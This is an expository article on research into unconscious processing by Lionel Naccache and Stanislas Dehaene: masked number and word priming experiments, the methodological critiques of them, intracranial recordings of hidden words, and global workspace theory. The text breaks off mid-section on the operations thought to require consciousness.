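# Lionel Naccache on unconscious processing and Le Nouvel Inconscient

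## Naccache's question and the first masked-number experiment

Lionel Naccache is a French neurologist who heads the department of clinical neurophysiology at the Pitié-Salpêtrière Hospital in Paris and studies consciousness and its disorders. He prepared his doctorate in cognitive neuroscience with the psychologist Stanislas Dehaene and received it in 2002, according to his curriculum vitae, Academia Europaea's *Lionel Naccache*. Together they tested how far the brain processes words and numbers that a person does not consciously see. In 2006 Naccache published *Le Nouvel Inconscient* ("The New Unconscious"), which argues that the unconscious studied in such experiments is largely incompatible with Freud's.

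The experiments began with a fairly narrow question, whether the brain can work out the meaning of a symbol that a person has not consciously seen. Written words and numerals make a demanding test because their meanings are conventions that readers have to learn. Nothing in the shape of a 6, for example, shows that it stands for more than 5. In *L’enregistrement de l’amygdale révèle un accès inconscient au sens des mots*, Gaillard and Naccache (2005) asked how abstract an unconscious representation can become and whether it ever reaches the level of meaning.

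Fifteen years before Naccache's first experiments, other psychologists had already claimed that the brain analyses a word or number that reaches us unconsciously, so FRM, a French foundation that funds medical research, is generous in crediting him with showing it first. The problems those psychologists ran into explain much about how he and Dehaene designed their experiments.

### Marcel's claim and Holender's objection

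In 1983 the psychologist Anthony Marcel reported that people respond to the meaning of words they cannot see. His participants had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, such as "tiger", or an invented one, such as "zeotil". Just before each string, Marcel flashed another word for a few tens of milliseconds and immediately covered it with a pattern. According to Gaillard and Naccache, people recognised "tiger" faster after a hidden "lion" than after an unrelated hidden word. If they had not seen "lion", their brains must have extracted enough of its meaning to connect it with "tiger".

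In *Un stimulus subliminal peut-il être traité au niveau sémantique ?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2009) reviewed Marcel's other evidence and the objections to each item. People trying to name a hidden word produced a different word with a related meaning about 6% of the time, but critics replied that guessing could account for this. A hidden colour word influenced decisions about the colour of a rectangle, but other researchers questioned whether the effect would replicate. Marcel also used ambiguous words. A visible "bank" that followed "river" favoured words that fitted the river sense, whereas a hidden "bank" also helped with "money", as if the unseen word had activated all its meanings at once.

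Daniel Holender's long 1986 review did the most damage to claims of unconscious reading. Holender examined experiments on masked words, and others using words outside the centre of gaze or messages played to an unattended ear, and argued that the researchers had tested awareness poorly. A participant who glimpses "lion" on even some trials will recognise "tiger" faster without any unconscious reading. An experimenter who claims unconscious reading therefore has to show that participants had no such glimpses, and Holender did not think Marcel had shown this. Finkbeiner and Friedman (2011), in *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*, write that before the late 1990s, every such claim was undermined by later research, mostly because of faulty methods.

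### One trial of the number task

Dehaene and Naccache used numbers. Digits are among the most common visual symbols, and their meaning is unambiguous. Dehaene (2003) suggested in *The neural bases of subliminal priming* that this may make unconscious processing of meaning easier to detect with numbers than with other words.

Dehaene (2009), in *Modulation subliminale de la prise de décision*, describes a single trial. The participant watches the centre of a screen. A random string of letters, GMavBE, appears for 71 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). The word SIX replaces it for 43 milliseconds, followed by another random string, HgKLeM, for 71 milliseconds, and finally the digit 9 for 200 milliseconds. The participant presses one button if the number is larger than 5 and another if it is smaller. Most people report seeing a flicker of letters and a 9.

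Hiding a brief stimulus between two patterns is called masking, and the letter strings are the masks. SIX is the prime, the hidden stimulus that comes first, and 9 is the target, the visible one to which the person responds. A prime is subliminal if the person cannot consciously see it even when attending to it. In this trial the prime and target are congruent, since both are larger than 5 and call for the same button. If the prime were ONE, they would be incongruent. The congruity effect is how much faster, or more accurately, people respond to the target when the prime is congruent than when it is incongruent.

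That effect is an indirect measure of how the brain processes the prime, because the experimenter infers the prime's influence from the response to the target without asking about the prime. For a direct measure, the experimenter explains that a hidden number precedes the visible one and asks the person to detect or classify it, guessing if necessary. The case for unconscious processing rests on finding that guesses about the prime are at chance while the prime still speeds up or slows down the response to the target.

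Researchers usually express performance on the direct test as d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

If the question is whether the hidden number is larger than 5, a hit is answering "larger" when the number is larger, and a false alarm is answering "larger" when it is smaller. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. The subtraction corrects for bias. Someone who nearly always says "larger" has about equally high rates of hits and false alarms, and so scores about zero.

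Someone with 52% hits and 50% false alarms has z values of 0.05 and 0, so d′ is 0.05. With equal numbers of large and small primes, this person is right 51% of the time, and it would take thousands of trials to distinguish that from guessing. Someone with 62% hits and 38% false alarms has z values of 0.31 and −0.31, so d′ is about 0.6. This person is right 62% of the time and, despite many mistakes, is clearly getting some information from the prime.

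### The 1998 experiment

Dehaene, Naccache and six colleagues published the number experiment in *Nature* in 1998. They used only the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 9, written as digits or words, and chose the prime and target independently from this set. Twelve people each completed 512 trials of the target task.

Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness?*, report that other volunteers took the visibility tests. Six people, with 96 trials each, judged whether a prime was present or absent and were right 56% of the time (d′ = 0.3). Seven people, with 112 trials each, judged whether the hidden item was a number or a random string and were right 54% of the time (d′ = 0.2). Neither score differed significantly from chance. The experimenters had picked 43 milliseconds because it was the longest prime duration for which this was true.

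In the target task, people responded 24 milliseconds faster on congruent trials than on incongruent ones, with response times of around half a second. The effect was consistent across the twelve participants, with a standard deviation of 13.5 milliseconds, which gives a t value of 6.16, far beyond what chance would produce. It appeared in every combination of digits and words. A hidden SIX sped up responses to a visible 9 although the two have no shape in common, so visual resemblance cannot explain the effect.

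A later replication raised doubts about whether the prime was really invisible. In *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020), Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues repeated the behavioural part of the experiment with 24 people and 256 trials per task. They asked participants directly whether the prime was larger or smaller than 5, a question Naccache and Dehaene had come to prefer by 2001 because it matches the target task better. Participants were right 55% of the time, about the same as in 1998, but with many more observations this was clearly above chance. When Meyen and colleagues kept only the first seven participants and their first 112 trials, the result was no longer significant. The chance-level performance in 1998 was probably due largely to the small size of the tests.

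They object mainly to how the two measures are compared. The direct test measures how well a person can classify one prime at a time, while the congruity effect is a difference between averages over thousands of trials. Averages can differ reliably even when each trial carries very little information. Meyen and colleagues give the example of newborn boys, who weigh slightly more than newborn girls. Anyone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55% of the time, but the average weights of 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls differ clearly, even though the averages are based on the same kind of information as the guesses.

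To put both measures on one scale, they converted response times into d′. For each participant, they labelled responses faster than that person's median as "congruent" and slower ones as "incongruent", then counted how often the label was right. They did not have the trial-by-trial data from the 1998 experiment, so they estimated its d′ from the published statistics. Zerweck and colleagues later repeated the analysis with new participants.

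| | 1998 experiment | 2020 replication | 2021 replication, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the target task | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Trials per person | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| Congruity effect | 24 ms | 12 ms | 11 ms |
| d′ from direct questions | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| d′ from response times | 0.29 (estimated) | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The last two rows are practically the same. Zerweck and colleagues also varied the prime's contrast, and its duration from 10 to 80 milliseconds. They found no setting at which response times carried more information about the prime than people's direct answers did. When the prime became easier to see, the direct answers carried more information than response times did.

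The congruity effect itself still holds, and Zerweck and colleagues say there is no doubt about it. But the 1998 behavioural data do not establish that the hidden numbers affected participants' hand responses more than participants could have reported. Nor do they show that participants consciously saw the primes. A forced guess can be right because of information the person has no experience of, so a d′ of 0.25 on a guessing test is compatible with seeing nothing at all. Meyen and colleagues leave that issue open, and their argument about the comparison does not depend on what a direct test measures.

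### Signs of a prepared hand movement

Response times show that the prime affected some stage of processing between vision and the manual response. To find out how far the prime was processed, the 1998 team recorded brain activity during the same task.

The motor cortex on each side of the brain controls the opposite hand. Shortly before a person presses a button, the voltage at the scalp becomes more negative over the side that controls the hand about to move. The team measured this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, and calculated the lateralized readiness potential. At an electrode over the left motor cortex, they subtracted the signal for right-hand responses from the signal for left-hand responses. They did the reverse at the matching electrode on the right, then added the two differences. Activity unrelated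 to the choice of hand cancels out, so the sum shows how strongly the brain is preparing the correct hand or, if the sign flips, the wrong one.

Dehaene reports that the index at first followed the prime alone. On incongruent trials, the motor cortex therefore began to prepare the hand that would have been correct for the hidden number, before the much larger response to the visible target overrode this small bias. This early preparation would speed responses on congruent trials and slow them on incongruent ones, producing the kind of difference in response times that the team had observed.

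The team also ran the task in a brain scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity much better than EEG, but it tracks changes in blood oxygen, which unfold over several seconds, too slowly to separate a prime from a target that follows it by about a tenth of a second. The equivalent index, calculated from the left and right motor cortex, was again larger on congruent trials.

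Finkbeiner and Friedman later found the same influence in reaching movements. Sixteen people reached to touch one letter if a picture showed a person and another if it showed an animal. Their fingers often started towards the answer that matched a hidden picture before correcting course. These people scored a d′ of −0.04 on the visibility test, so the result is hard to explain by glimpses of the hidden pictures. Zerweck and colleagues argue that the brain signals from 1998 also need converting to d′ before being compared with direct answers, but they leave that to future research.

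### An instruction applied to an unseen number

Halfway through the experiment the participants swapped hands. Those who had pressed with the right hand for "larger" now pressed with the left, and a hidden 6 now prepared their left hand instead of their right. The link between the number and the hand therefore came from the instructions the experimenters had given them a few minutes earlier, not from a lifelong association.

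From this, Dehaene, Naccache and their colleagues drew their boldest conclusion. They reasoned that participants had consciously prepared a chain of operations for the task: identify the number, compare it with 5, choose the hand, get the movement ready. The hidden number then went through the same chain, although participants didn't know it was there and hadn't meant to apply the instructions to it. According to Finkbeiner and Friedman, many researchers were sceptical because the standard view held that unconscious processes run independently of conscious strategies. Most specialists now accept this part of the claim, that attention and expectation affect what happens to a subliminal stimulus.

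The claim about meaning depends on the comparison with 5, which is the weakest step in the argument. The same four numbers served as primes and as targets. Over 512 trials, participants pressed a button in response to each visible digit and number word about 64 times. After enough repetitions, seeing SIX might have triggered the right hand without the participant working out that six is more than five. Swapping hands does not rule this out, since participants could have learned new links between numbers and hands in the second half. A hidden SIX would then prepare a hand movement, as the recordings showed, without its meaning playing any part.

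## Reaction-time experiments: meaning, learned responses and attention

### Word fragments that mimic meaning

In *Parts Outweigh the Whole (Word) in Unconscious Analysis of Meaning* (2000), Abrams and Greenwald, two psychologists at the University of Washington, showed how easily a learned response can be mistaken for unconscious reading. Students first practised sorting visible words into pleasant and unpleasant ones. They then continued sorting while a masked word appeared for 33 milliseconds before each visible one. An exclamation mark signalled when to respond, roughly 400 milliseconds after the visible word appeared. People make many mistakes at that speed, and Abrams and Greenwald measured priming by whether the masked word shifted those mistakes towards "pleasant" or "unpleasant".

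They first joined pieces of practised words into nonsense strings, such as "anrm" from "angel" and "warm", and "biut" from "bile" and "smut". When hidden, these strings had about four-fifths of the effect of whole practised words. In the next experiment, with 34 people, the pieces formed real words of the opposite meaning. After practice on "smut" and "bile", a hidden "smile" made people more likely to answer "unpleasant", and a hidden "tumor", assembled from "tulip" and "humor", made "pleasant" more likely. If the students had unconsciously understood "smile", it should have made them more likely to answer "pleasant".

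Abrams and Greenwald then tested hidden words that shared few fragments with the practised ones. These words had no reliable effect on 12 people, although they primed 15 others who had practised on them. Damian reported a similar lack of priming in 2001, using a task in which people judged the size of the objects that words name.

Dehaene accepted that the 1998 number experiment was open to the same explanation.

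### Hidden numbers that participants had never answered

In 2001, Naccache and Dehaene replied by adding new primes. The visible targets were still 1, 4, 6 and 9, but the hidden primes now included 2, 3, 7 and 8. Participants never pressed a button in response to these four numbers as targets, so they had no opportunity to learn a link between, say, a 7 and the right hand. The new primes still produced a congruity effect. *Mechanisms of subliminal response priming* (Kiesel, Kunde and Hoffmann, 2008) disputes what the result means, but describes the effect as similar in size to that of the practised numbers. Dehaene adds that the congruity effect was present from the first block of trials and did not change with practice, whereas a learned link should strengthen. Other groups replicated the result with new primes, though Dehaene knew of one failure, in Sid Kouider's doctoral thesis.

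However, participants could see something of the primes. The average d′ in the first of the 2001 experiments was about 0.6, so Holender's objection about glimpsed primes applies to it too.

Dehaene puts more weight on a second effect, which he calls quantity priming. People respond faster to a 9 after a hidden 9 than after a hidden 6. The benefit is just as large when the prime is the word NINE, and it shrinks steadily as the prime gets further from the target, from 9 to 8 to 7 to 6. Learned responses cannot explain this, since all these primes call for the same button. The shared name "nine" could explain why NINE helps with 9, but not why 8 helps more than 6, so this effect is better evidence that people process the meaning of hidden numbers than the results with new primes are.

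### A joint experiment by both camps

The two groups then worked together to find out why unpractised numbers had worked as primes and unpractised words had not. *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing* (2003), which Greenwald and Abrams wrote with Naccache and Dehaene, lists three differences between the earlier studies. One study used words and measured errors, while the other used numbers and measured response times. The primes were also harder to see in the word study, with a d′ of about 0.1.

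They repeated the procedure from the word study with numbers. Twenty-seven students judged whether two-digit numbers were larger or smaller than 55. For half of the students, the targets contained only the digits 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and the hidden primes only 2, 3, 7 and 8. For the other half, the two sets were swapped. No prime therefore shared a digit with any target the student had seen.

The primes still affected responses. Greenwald and colleagues measured priming as a d′ for how well students' button presses matched the hidden number when they were responding to the visible one, and obtained 0.175. When the students were asked to classify the primes, d′ was 0.086. So new numbers had an effect even when they were much harder to see than in 2001. The primes needed little processing, though, because the first digit of each was enough to place it above or below 55.

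In two further experiments, the meaning of a number conflicted with what participants had just practised. In one, with 40 people, half saw only targets in the fifties, such as 52 or 56, and had to rely on the second digit. A hidden 16 then biased them towards answering "larger", because its 6 had appeared only in numbers above 55. In the other, 35 people practised on sets such as 16, 19, 46 and 49 for "smaller" and 72, 73, 82 and 83 for "larger". A hidden 37 then biased them towards "larger", because both its digits had belonged to large numbers. These people were still thinking about quantity, since they made errors on 17% of visible numbers far from 55 and 25% of those near it, the usual pattern when people compare magnitudes.

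In four such comparisons, meaning had the stronger effect once and recent practice twice, while in the fourth neither had the stronger effect. A few minutes of practice can evidently outweigh years of knowing that 37 is less than 55. The group repeated the word experiment with unpractised primes and again found no effect. They suggest that people may process the meaning of digits faster because digits are so common and have one main meaning each, while a 400-millisecond deadline may lead people sorting words to rely on fragments.

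### Action triggers

Wilfried Kunde, Andrea Kiesel and Joachim Hoffmann proposed in 2003 that even the new primes had worked without the brain analysing their meaning. On their account, a person who expects to compare numbers with 5 uses the numbers' meaning beforehand to decide which hand to use for each one. The person then stores the numbers as action triggers, stimuli already linked to a response. When a hidden 3 appears, the brain only has to match its shape to a stored trigger.

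On this account, the 2001 result arose because someone who keeps seeing 1 and 4 as targets will probably also prepare for 2 and 3, which lie between them. The account also makes predictions that a purely semantic account does not. When Kunde and his colleagues used 3 and 4 as the small targets, hidden 1s and 2s had essentially no effect, even though they are further below 5. Hidden number words had no effect when all the targets were digits, nor did hidden digits when all the targets were number words.

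Kiesel and colleagues extended the idea to words. People judged whether objects were larger or smaller than a football. New hidden words produced a congruity effect when there were forty target words, but not when there were only four, presumably because people who have met "knife", "mug" and "cup" begin to expect something like "spoon". This would also explain why Damian, and Abrams and Greenwald, who had used 12 and 16 targets, found no such effect.

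The joint 2003 experiment gives a weak hint in the same direction. Primes made from 2, 3, 7 and 8, whose first digits fall between those of the targets, had a somewhat larger effect than primes made from 1, 4, 6 and 9, but the difference was far from significant.

Reynvoet, Gevers and Caessens (2005) argued that hidden primes reach the motor system through their meaning. Van Opstal, Reynvoet and Verguts challenged the finding about notation in the same year. They reproduced it when they masked the primes with random letters, but when they used hash signs instead, hidden number words affected responses to digits and hidden digits affected responses to words. They concluded that the letter masks had blocked the processing of meaning.

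Kunde, Kiesel and Hoffmann (2005), in *On the masking and disclosure of unconscious elaborate processing*, proposed the simpler explanation that hash signs hide numbers less well than letters do. In Van Opstal's data, d′ was practically zero with letter masks and as high as 0.27 with hash signs. Someone who occasionally glimpses a number word may start to prepare for number words. To test this, Kunde and colleagues kept the letter masks and lengthened the primes to 72 milliseconds. Sixteen people responding to digits now showed a congruity effect of about 10 milliseconds from number words, compared with about 40 from digits. Responses were no faster when a hidden word was numerically close to the target. They averaged 424, 421 and 417 milliseconds at distances of 1, 2 and 3, a slight trend opposite to the one expected from quantity priming.

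Sixteen people are too few to rule out a small effect of distance, and Kunde and colleagues do not claim that unconscious processing of meaning is impossible. But on their account, the effect of the new primes is not evidence for it, as Naccache and Dehaene had thought. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) still describes the 2001 experiment as having excluded a stimulus–response connection. The experiment excluded a connection learned through practice, but participants could have prepared one without practice. The evidence for processing of meaning in these experiments is therefore mostly quantity priming, which action triggers do not explain.

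### Priming depends on when people expect the target

Both sides agree that preparation matters. This conflicts with the older view that unconscious processes are automatic, meaning that they run without attention and regardless of what the person is trying to do. In a typical masking experiment, however, the target always appears at the same moment in each trial, and participants focus their attention then. The prime appears just before the target and might benefit from the same attention.

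Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002), in *Unconscious Masked Priming Depends on Temporal Attention*, separated the two in three experiments with 12 people each. Participants again compared a visible number (the target) with 5, after a hidden number (the prime) was shown for 29 milliseconds. The researchers changed only how well participants could predict when the target would appear, and compared identical pairs of prime and target.

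| How participants knew when to expect the target | Congruity effect when they expected it | Congruity effect when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| It always came at the same time | 19 ms | none reliable |
| A green square preceded it | 13.5 ms | 0.7 ms |
| The word "early" predicted it | 14.4 ms | 2.5 ms |

In the last experiment, the word "early" or "late" correctly indicated when the target would appear 80% of the time. Late targets showed priming even after the word "early", which looks like an exception. Naccache and colleagues had expected this, because a person who expects an early target and does not get one knows that a late one is coming.

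People also responded more slowly when they could not predict the target, so the prime's influence might have faded before they responded. To check, Naccache and colleagues compared the slower half of responses to expected targets with the faster half of responses to unexpected ones. The slow responses still showed an effect of 16.4 milliseconds, while the fast ones showed an unreliable effect of 3.8 milliseconds. Even the benefit of repeating the same digit as prime and target appeared only with attention, which suggests that attention acts at an early stage of processing.

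Other researchers had found that unattended words could activate their meaning, and Naccache and colleagues do not conclude that the brain ignores everything outside attention. They suggest instead that a heavily masked stimulus is so weak that it needs amplification to have any effect. They also propose a revised definition of automatic processing, in which conscious intentions can affect how a hidden prime is processed, but a person cannot use the prime to choose a new strategy.

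Later work on word meaning supports the dependence on attention. According to *Specifying attentional top-down influences on subsequent unconscious semantic processing*, masked words prime related words more or less strongly depending on the person's available attention and current task. Processing can start without deliberate intention and still require the person to be mentally prepared for it.

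### Hidden words with two meanings

Marcel's report that a hidden "bank" activates both its meanings, whatever word comes before it, remained one of the main arguments for automatic processing. In 2016 Rohaut, Alario, Naccache and colleagues tested this with French words in *Unconscious semantic processing of polysemous words is not automatic*. A typical trial, in translation, showed "hand", then a hidden "palm", then "wrist" or "tree". Participants decided whether the last item was a real word. If Marcel was right, "palm" should have helped with "tree" as well as "wrist".

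The first experiment, with 32 people, found no priming from hidden words. For the second, with 48 people, Rohaut and colleagues weakened the masks and showed the context word for longer. Overall, people still responded only 2 milliseconds faster to "hand, palm, wrist" than to a sequence ending in an unrelated word when "palm" was hidden, compared with 14 milliseconds faster when it was visible.

Rohaut and colleagues then divided the participants by the hand they used to answer "word". Those who used the right hand showed an effect for "wrist" but none for "tree". Those who used the left showed no reliable effect for either. Nobody had predicted this. In the third experiment, each person used both arrangements. The researchers report that in both response times and brain recordings, the priming appeared only when right-handed people answered "word" with the right hand.

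If this is right, a visible word determines which meaning of a hidden word becomes active, and even the choice of hand affects the outcome. Both effects would be odd for an automatic process. In *What are the boundaries of unconscious semantic cognition?*, Rohaut and Naccache (2018) therefore describe unconscious processing of ambiguous words as very similar to conscious processing. The Paris Brain Institute's *unconscious under conscious influence* presents the result without mentioning the hand.

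The evidence is weaker than these summaries suggest. Rohaut and colleagues write that they adjusted the masking and other conditions until they found priming, which makes false positives more likely. In the second experiment, participants also saw "hand" for 700 milliseconds, and because "hand" is itself related to "wrist", some of the advantage for "wrist" could have come from the visible word. The first experiment had controlled for this by placing an unrelated hidden word between two related visible ones, but the second dropped that control. "Tree" is a cleaner test because only the hidden word connects it with the sequence, and the effect for "tree" was zero. The 2002 experiments are much stronger evidence against automatic processing.

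### Comparing direct and indirect measures

All these studies rely on inferring an unconscious effect from chance-level answers about the prime. Meyen, Zerweck and their colleagues challenged this inference for the 1998 experiment. A simple calculation shows why it can fail.

If response times on each kind of trial have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the 24-millisecond effect from 1998 corresponds to a d′ of 24/100, or 0.24. The best way to guess from one response time whether the trial was congruent is to call it congruent if the time falls below the midpoint of the two averages. The midpoint is 12 milliseconds, or 0.12 standard deviations, from each average, so the guess will be right about 55% of the time. With 12 people and 256 trials of each kind per person, random variation in the overall difference is only about 2.6 milliseconds, so the average effect is clear even though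 a single response reveals almost nothing. A person who scores 55% on a short direct test may therefore appear to be guessing, even though their answers contain as much information about the prime as the response times do.

The joint 2003 study allows a fairer comparison than most because it reported both measures as d′. Button presses, the indirect measure, matched the hidden number with a d′ of 0.175, or about 53.5% of the time. Direct answers matched it with a d′ of 0.086, or 51.7%. The indirect measure was higher by 0.09, but the published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.06 for that difference, so it is not reliable.

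Greenwald and colleagues instead plotted each person's priming against that person's visibility score, fitted a straight line, and estimated the priming at zero visibility as 0.154, clearly above zero. But a visibility score from 192 trials has a standard error of about 0.18, and the 27 students' scores had a standard deviation of 0.205, so most of the differences between students were noise. Such noise flattens the line, which keeps the estimate at zero close to the average priming whether or not priming depends on visibility. Abrams and Greenwald acknowledged the problem in 2000 but argued that it arises when average visibility is well above zero, and in their data it was not. *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* describes a study by Kiefer in which people with lower visibility scores showed more priming, but warns that a strongly negative score can mean that someone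 saw the primes and mixed up the buttons.

Direct tests can also miss information that people briefly had. In the joint study, priming reached a d′ of about 0.6 in the fastest responses and disappeared in those slower than about half a second. But students were told to take their time on the direct test, so whatever they had picked up from the prime may have faded before they answered. They also found the test frustrating, which may have lowered their scores.

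The attention study has a similar gap. None of its 36 participants reported seeing a prime, and the average d′ in each experiment was within 0.1 of zero, but each average came from only 12 people. In the third experiment, the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval extending at least 0.28 on either side of the average. A 14-millisecond effect, with the same assumed spread of 100 milliseconds, corresponds to a d′ of 0.14, well within that range. This uncertainty leaves open whether the primes influenced people's reaction times more than their guesses, but it does not affect the finding about attention, which compares identical primes under different expectations.

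Much of this criticism does not apply to the reversed effects. Anyone who clearly saw 37 would lean towards "smaller", and anyone who read "smile" would lean towards "pleasant". The hidden stimuli pushed people the other way, so recognising the whole number or word cannot explain the result, however sensitive the direct test was, though glimpsing a single digit or a few letters might. The reversed effects are among the best behavioural signs that a stimulus can influence people who do not recognise it. In these cases, the stimulus's learned associations outweighed its meaning.

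## Brain recordings, the limits of unconscious processing and the case of machines

Response times vary so much that a small effect of meaning is easy to miss, but brain recordings can single out a region that responds to a particular kind of meaning. Naccache and Dehaene had done this for numbers in 2001. Dehaene recounts in *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* that fMRI showed parietal areas on both sides of the brain responding differently when a hidden number repeated the visible one, even if one was a word and the other a digit.

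### Hidden words and the amygdala

Naccache, Gaillard and colleagues (2005), in *A direct intracranial record of emotions evoked by subliminal words*, recorded from the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that responds to threatening faces, sounds and words. Their patients were three women with drug-resistant epilepsy, in whom surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. Ten of the electrodes were in the amygdala, which turned out not to be involved in the seizures.

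On some trials, a French word appeared for 29 milliseconds between a row of hash signs and a row of ampersands. On the others, the researchers left out the ampersands, and the word was easy to read. The women classified every word as threatening, like "danger", or neutral, like "cousin", and guessed when they saw no word. The 92 hidden words never appeared among the 92 visible ones, so the women could not learn responses to them as Abrams and Greenwald's students had.

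The women's guesses about the hidden words gave d′ values of 0.2, 0.0 and −0.05. Afterwards they recognised none of these words in a list, but more than 89% of the visible ones. In a further block of 92 trials they never reported a word or the feeling of having seen one. With 276 trials, the first woman's score has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the guessing test alone cannot rule out a little usable information in her case.

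At five of the ten electrodes, including at least one in each woman, the voltage differed between threatening and neutral hidden words. The difference emerged about 800 milliseconds after the word and peaked at about 870. The words' length and frequency did not affect it, nor did the hand assigned to "threatening". Visible words produced a larger difference at seven electrodes, including the same five, and it peaked earlier, at 600 to 650 milliseconds. To test whether chance could explain the effects, Naccache and colleagues reshuffled the trials 1,000 times for each electrode that showed one. A difference that lasted as long as the real one appeared in less than 5% of the reshuffles. At that rate, ten electrodes would produce fewer than one false positive on average.

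Three patients are enough to show that a human brain can detect the threatening meaning of a word the person has not consciously seen, but too few to show how common this is. All three were taking epilepsy drugs, and the researchers warn that their results may not generalise to healthy people. Twelve healthy volunteers classified threatening words faster than neutral ones when the words were visible, but not when they were hidden. The finding therefore lacks behavioural support, though the absence of a behavioural effect also makes action triggers an unlikely explanation, since they work by preparing a response.

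A response at 870 milliseconds is slow. Researchers had thought that automatic amygdala responses depended on a fast, crude analysis that largely bypasses the cortex. Naccache and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the cortex had to read the word first. None of the visibility tests supports the alternative explanation that the women slowly became aware of the words. Naccache and colleagues tentatively suggest that the women's efforts to sense something about each word amplified a weak signal without making it conscious.

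A year later the group found an effect on behaviour. In *Le contenu émotionnel des mots peut moduler leur accès à la conscience*, Gaillard, Del Cul and colleagues (2006) describe tests of 12 and then 24 healthy people. They varied the delay between word and mask so that the words ranged from almost invisible to clear. Half of the words were heavily masked at first, so most people had not yet seen them when the masking reached a middle level. At that level, people correctly read out threatening words more often than neutral ones and rated them as more visible. The effect held even for words that differ by one letter, such as *plaie* (wound) and *pluie* (rain). If a threatening meaning makes a word easier to see, the brain must have processed that meaning before the person saw the word.

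A tendency to guess frightening words could explain some of this. Someone who makes out every letter except the third and always guesses *plaie* will do better on the threatening words. But when people misread a word, they named a negative word more often if the real one was negative, which a fixed habit of guessing would not produce.

A more recent fMRI study of 21 people, *Unaware processing of words activates experience-derived information in conceptual-semantic brain networks* (Ghio, Cassone and Tettamanti, 2025), found that unseen names of objects people can handle activated areas involved in seeing and using such objects. Unseen emotion words did not raise average activity in areas involved in emotion, and left only a pattern that a statistical classifier could detect.

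### Hidden and visible words across the brain

The amygdala recordings show that the brain processes some of a hidden word's meaning, but they leave open what differs when a person sees the word. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) compared responses to hidden and visible words at 176 recording sites in ten epilepsy patients. They again showed each word for 29 milliseconds, but left out the second mask when the word was meant to be visible. To isolate the activity due to the word, they subtracted the response to a blank screen shown with the same masks. The patients judged the words' emotional tone, with an average d′ of 0.02 for hidden words and 2.24 for visible ones.

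| Part of the brain | Sites | Responded to hidden words | Responded to visible words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital lobe (vision) | 55 | 22 (40%) | 42 (76%) |
| Temporal lobe | 78 | 11 (14%) | 49 (63%) |
| Parietal lobe | 24 | 4 (17%) | 12 (50%) |
| Frontal lobe | 19 | 6 (32%) | 18 (95%) |
| All sites | 176 | 43 (24%) | 121 (69%) |

For roughly the first 200 milliseconds, hidden and visible words produced very similar activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain. The response to hidden words then died away, while the response to visible words grew and spread forward. Responses lasted 60 milliseconds on average for hidden words and 378 for visible ones. Visible words also made activity at distant sites more synchronized, mostly in rhythms of 13 to 30 cycles per second, and activity at one site better predicted later activity at another. Hidden words increased fast local rhythms but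 did not produce this long-distance coordination.

The contrast was largest in the frontal lobe, but this result rests on 19 sites. Surgeons had placed the electrodes for medical reasons, and large parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex had none. The evidence that visibility made more difference in the frontal lobe than in the occipital lobe was borderline (p = 0.05). Nearly a third of the frontal sites also responded to hidden words, a higher proportion than in the temporal lobe, so frontal activity alone does not show that someone has seen a word.

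### The global workspace

Gaillard and colleagues designed the comparison to test the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1989. Dehaene, working first with the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and then with Naccache, developed a version based on neurons. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces or finding one's way, which work unconsciously and in parallel but share a workspace of limited capacity. In his lectures at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) explains that at any moment a single coalition of processors sends its output to the workspace, which broadcasts it to all the others. Information that reaches the workspace is available for speech, memory, evaluation and deliberate action.

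In the theory, neurons with long-distance connections play this role in the brain. They are especially common in the prefrontal cortex. Seeing a word consciously requires three conditions. First, neurons in the visual areas must represent the word. Second, their activity must be strong and long enough to reach the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Third, signals travelling forward from vision and signals of attention travelling back must reinforce one another until the activity sustains itself across much of the brain, which the theory calls ignition. A masked word meets only the first condition. The theory therefore predicts that masked and visible words share an early response, but that only visible words then produce a long, widespread one. The recordings broadly matched this prediction.

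The 2009 team points out two other possible sources of the difference. A mask degrades the visual signal as well as keeping it from consciousness, so part of the difference may come from image quality. Patients could also do the task only with words they had seen, so some of the later activity may come from judging the word and choosing a button. The researchers reply that task instructions also affect how the brain processes hidden stimuli, but this reduces the second problem without eliminating it.

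An experiment by Del Cul and colleagues, which Dehaene describes, deals better with the first. They flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and followed it with a mask. When the mask came 50 milliseconds after the digit's onset, people saw the digit on some trials and missed it on others, although the display was the same. Brain activity followed the same course for about 270 milliseconds, then surged in frontal and parietal areas when people saw the digit. The degraded image cannot explain this difference. But people still had more to judge and report when they saw the digit, and some neuroscientists attribute the frontal activity to this extra judging and reporting. They place the basis of conscious experience mainly in the sensory areas at the back of the brain.

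### Three operations reserved for consciousness

If so much processing can happen unconsciously, consciousness may be necessary only for certain kinds. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, proposed three such kinds, and called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

The first is keeping information active over time. The effect of a hidden prime disappears within a few hundred milliseconds. Reaching movements show a similar limit. When an optical illusion makes an object look shorter than it is, people who reach for it immediately still open their fingers to nearly the right width. If they have to wait after the object disappears, their grip begins to follow the illusion, as though the accurate measurement that guided the immediate reach could not be stored.

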